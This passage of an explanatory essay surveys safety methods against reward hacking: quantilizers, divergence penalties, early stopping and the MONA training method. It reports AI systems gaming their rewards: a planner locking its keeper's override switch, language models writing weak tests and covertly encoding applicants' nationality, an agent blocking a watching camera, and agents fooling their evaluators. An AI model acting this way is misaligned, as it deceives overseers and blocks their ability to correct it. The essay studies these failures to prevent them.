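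The paper also concedes that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually correct the function once they have seen a failure. But it argues that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. That distinction is reasonable, but the record of benign failures comes from agents whose mistakes people could survive and study, so it doesn't strongly support either side. For a planner that tends one plant, correcting the function after each mistake works well.

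#### A revised definition of catastrophe

The same researchers have since replaced both baselines. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call their earlier kind of definition "problematic" because it relies on what a competent agent with an unrelated goal would do, which isn't obvious in every environment.

The new upper baseline, $V^\emptyset$, is the value that people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Falling below it is bad but not always catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase. The lower baseline, $V^\perp$, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. To make this exact, the paper considers all probability distributions over histories that are independent of the true reward, and takes the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic if

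$$V\le \eta\,V^\perp+(1-\eta)\,V^\emptyset,$$

where $\eta$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the benefit of human activity the agent has undone.

In a small grid world where a person gradually moves toward a favorite square, the upper baseline is about 7.8. About 4.1 of that comes from progress the person has already made and 3.7 from further progress. The lower baseline is 0, so a performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

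A second example uses the building game Minecraft, with a billion cells that can each hold one of 440 things. A program of 12 symbols can describe a world where every cell is random. No program that short is likely to describe a pleasant city, so the lower baseline amounts to losing the city. A program that short is also unlikely to describe a city of giant spiders for a designer who fears them, so the lower baseline is much better than what a malicious agent would produce. Marklund and colleagues prefer this baseline because the usual worry is about agents that are indifferent to people, not agents that hate them. Cross and colleagues, by contrast, reserve the unqualified word "catastrophic" for the worst possible value.

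The new paper defines catastrophe but doesn't prove when it will happen. Under the earlier theorem's assumptions, the two lower baselines should be about the same. If every outcome has the same expected reward before anybody knows the true function, then using an unrelated goal to choose an outcome is no better or worse than drawing one at random. The change of baseline matters in more realistic settings, where an unrelated goal might happen to leave people's achievements alone.

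### A moderate amount of search

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also contains a more hopeful theorem, which its authors call Goldilocks' law. It starts from a distribution $P_0$ over policies that nobody has tuned, and lets the agent move away from it to a limited extent. The agent chooses a policy $\pi$ with probability

$$P_\lambda(\pi)\propto P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)},$$

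where $\hat f(\pi)$ is the expected written reward and $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. At $\lambda=0$ the agent ignores the written reward, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a full maximiser.

The theorem shows that however few bits the designer can supply, some written function and some positive $\lambda$ do better than the contemporary value. It requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. Marklund and colleagues prove it by adding random noise to a tiny multiple of the true reward. A slight increase in $\lambda$ then favours the better starting policies on average, because the noise is unrelated to their quality.

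The theorem proves some improvement, possibly a tiny one, for one specially built function. It doesn't show which $\lambda$ a designer should use, and the paper's claim that the right limit "yields valuable outcomes" is stronger than what the theorem proves.

The shop example shows what the designer hopes for. Suppose a neighbour is a trusted gardener. In half of their four-day plans, they tend the plant every day; in one in 10,000, they buy two plants from the shop; in the rest, they just wait. The written function leaves out the price of the plants, so it scores these plans at 9.6, 16 and 0, when their true values are 9.6, −14 and 0. The planner starts from the neighbour's habits and applies the formula above.

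| Pressure λ | Chance of tending every day | Chance of buying two plants | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.01% | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 0.5% | 9.4 |
| 1 | 89.3% | 10.7% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 98.6% | −13.7 |

A little pressure almost doubles the neighbour's result, but under a lot of pressure the planner buys plants nearly every time. The designer can't work out the best $\lambda$ from the written function, because the best value depends on a mistake the designer hasn't noticed. The methods below are meant to provide some guarantee even when the designer doesn't know what the mistake is.

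### Sampling from the best plans

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in *Quantilizers* (2016). The designer chooses a trusted distribution of plans, such as those a competent person might make, and a fraction $q$. The program ranks the plans by utility and draws one at random from the top $q$ of the distribution. With $q=1\%$, it draws from the best-scoring 1% of the plans that person might make.

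No plan can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Let $p(a)$ be the trusted probability of plan $a$, $P_q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer, and $h(a)$ any harm that is never negative. Then

$$\sum_a P_q(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,h(a).$$

At $q=1\%$, expected harm is therefore at most 100 times what sampling from the trusted distribution would cause. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or includes it in the utility function. Among all rules that give no plan more than 100 times its probability under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected written utility, because it gives the best-scoring plans as much probability as that limit allows.

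When the planner draws from the top $q=1\%$ of the neighbour's plans, it buys plants 1% of the time and otherwise tends every day, for an average true value of 9.36. The neighbour's purchases lose an average of 0.0014 per plan, and the planner's lose 0.14, exactly 100 times as much. At $q=0.01\%$, the top fraction contains only plans that buy plants, so the quantilizer does as badly as a maximiser.

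A planner that draws $n$ plans from the trusted distribution and takes the best has a similar guarantee, since no plan can become more than $n$ times as likely. In the first table, this limited the chance of a loophole to just under 1% when the planner compared 100 plans, up from 0.01%. The cross-entropy method loses the guarantee after its first round, because it no longer draws from the trusted distribution.

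The bound weakens when the planner decides repeatedly. A planner that draws a new four-day plan 91 times a year has about a 60% chance of making at least one purchase in that time, compared with about 1% for the neighbour. Sampling each action separately is even riskier. Over four actions at $q=1\%$, a particular sequence can become up to $100^4$ (a hundred million) times as likely.

A quantilizer also rarely uses plans that are very rare in the trusted distribution, even if they are brilliant. With $q=1\%$, it can make a plan at most 100 times as likely, so it would use a one-in-a-million plan at most once in 10,000 times. The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If that distribution leads to disaster once in 1,000 times, the same quantilizer's chance of disaster could be as high as 10%.

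Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilizers because people might find them easier to redirect than maximisers after discovering a mistake. The planner that bought shop plants could have protected its score by blocking a correction. A quantilizer that samples from ordinary gardening plans will rarely draw one that interferes with its keeper.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can subtract a penalty for departing from trusted behavior instead of capping each plan's probability. Developers commonly do this when they train language models by reinforcement learning, with an earlier version of the model as the trusted policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also produces the formula for $P_\lambda$ above.

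Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue for a different penalty in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They assume that the written and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ under the trusted policy. They measure distance with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2=\sum_x \frac{\mu(x)^2}{\mu_0(x)}-1,$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the share of time that the new policy spends in situation $x$ and $\mu_0(x)$ is the trusted policy's share. If $\hat g$ is the gain in written reward and $g$ the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the trusted policy, then

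$$g\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\hat g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The formula comes from splitting the written reward into two parts, one that tracks the true reward and one that is unrelated to it. A policy can gain from the unrelated part only by moving away from trusted behavior, and the square root is the most it can gain that way.

In the shop example, we can treat each of the neighbour's plans as one situation. The written and true values have a correlation of 0.998 because they differ in only one plan out of 10,000. A designer couldn't see the risk of always buying from that correlation alone. Always tending has a chi-squared distance of 1 from the neighbour's habits, while always buying has a distance of 9,999. The formula therefore guarantees that always tending raises the true value by at least 4.5, but it allows for a loss of up to 18.8 from always buying. The actual loss is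 almost exactly that large.

The Kullback-Leibler distances are 0.7 and 9.2, so they separate the two policies much less sharply. A large gain in written utility could easily outweigh a distance of 9.2.

To use the guarantee, the designer must estimate the correlation, which requires some true evaluations of trusted behavior. A small sample could easily miss the one plan in 10,000. The method also inherits the trusted policy's limits, as a quantilizer does. Marklund and colleagues add that doing worse than a trusted policy isn't always harmful, since the policy might have been very good.

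### Stopping early

A training program improves a policy gradually, so the designer can stop it before it finishes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) works out when to stop. The paper treats policies as points and the written and true rewards as two directions, as in the triangle described earlier.

At first the program can move straight in the direction of the written reward, and this raises the true reward as long as the directions of the two rewards are less than 90° apart. Then it reaches the edge of what any policy can achieve and has to move along that edge. Each new edge turns it further from the written direction, and at some point the true reward may begin to fall.

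Suppose the designer believes that the written and true directions are at most 30° apart. The program stops when its next move would be more than 60° from the written direction. If the designer is right, every move the program makes is within 90° of the true direction, so the true reward can't fall.

Because the rule allows for every possible true reward within 30°, it often stops when continuing would have been fine. In the three-state example with a common state, an instrumental goal and a terminal goal, the edge from staying at the instrumental goal to always moving can be nearly perpendicular to the true reward. With a success probability of 1/100 and a large terminal reward, the rule would stop the agent from taking that edge, leaving it at the worst policy, unless the designer knew the true direction to within about half a degree.

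A planner that searches afresh each day can stop its search after fewer rounds. This serves the same purpose as interrupting a long training run, but without the geometric guarantee. Shortening the horizon also limits the search and reduces the influence of errors in the world model, but it can make the planner put off a harvest forever.

### Approving one step at a time

Some harmful plans need several steps, and the early steps bring no reward by themselves. The planner locked its keeper's override switch only because it could buy plants afterwards. MONA, a training method that Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, removes the incentive for these early steps.

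Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA gives an action credit only for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action looks for the future. The overseer may think far ahead, but the agent gains nothing from what actually happens later. This resembles the planner with a one-day horizon and a leaf value supplied by the overseer. If the keeper sees no good reason to lock the switch, locking it scores badly today, and the purchases it would permit tomorrow don't count.

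Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings.

| Setting | What ordinary training produced | With MONA |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program | Easy tests that faulty code could pass | The model kept writing useful tests |
| A language model summarises a loan application, then decides on it, under a reward biased by nationality | Summaries that secretly encoded the applicant's nationality | The model didn't learn to encode it |
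| An agent on a grid should push one box into a hole, while a camera watches for the first box | The agent blocked the camera with a box and pushed in more | The agent pushed in one box |

In each setting, it was enough that the first step on its own didn't look useful to the overseer, who didn't have to recognise the whole scheme.

The method leaves single-step loopholes open. A one-day planner that scores camera images would still hang a photograph in front of the camera, because doing so raises the score that same day. MONA also loses good plans whose first steps the overseer doesn't understand. A gardener might prune a healthy plant in spring to get a better crop, but an overseer who knew nothing about pruning would mark that step down. The agent's foresight can then be no better than the overseer's, which matters little for growing tomatoes but is a serious limit when people use an agent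 for problems they can't solve themselves.

### Whether to search for the highest rating at all

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in his 2022 essay *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* against building agents to find the plan that some evaluator rates highest. For such an agent, a plan that fools the evaluator is a success, and a more intelligent agent is better at finding such plans. Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with a child who cares about his mother's opinion of how hard he works. The second child gains from deceiving her. Turner would rather have agents whose learned values guide which plans they think of, so that they never search for whatever produces the highest rating.

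One answer is that every agent has to judge its plans somehow. Even an agent that truly wants tomatoes chooses the plan that it predicts will produce the most, so it too favours plans whose results it overestimates. But it has a reason to guard against overestimates, because they don't get it any more tomatoes. It can distrust a plan that looks too good, or look for a second opinion. A planner that simply maximises a written number has no standard by which a high score could be a mistake. It would have one if it were unsure of its utility function and the right function were among its candidates.

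Another answer is that the evaluator only has to withstand plans that the agent can find. An agent that searches weakly, or samples from trusted behavior, won't find most misleading plans. Designers could also improve the evaluator as the agent becomes more capable. Turner's objection is strongest when the agent improves faster than the evaluator and searches without limits. It is much weaker for a planner that ranks a hundred plans an ordinary gardener might have suggested.
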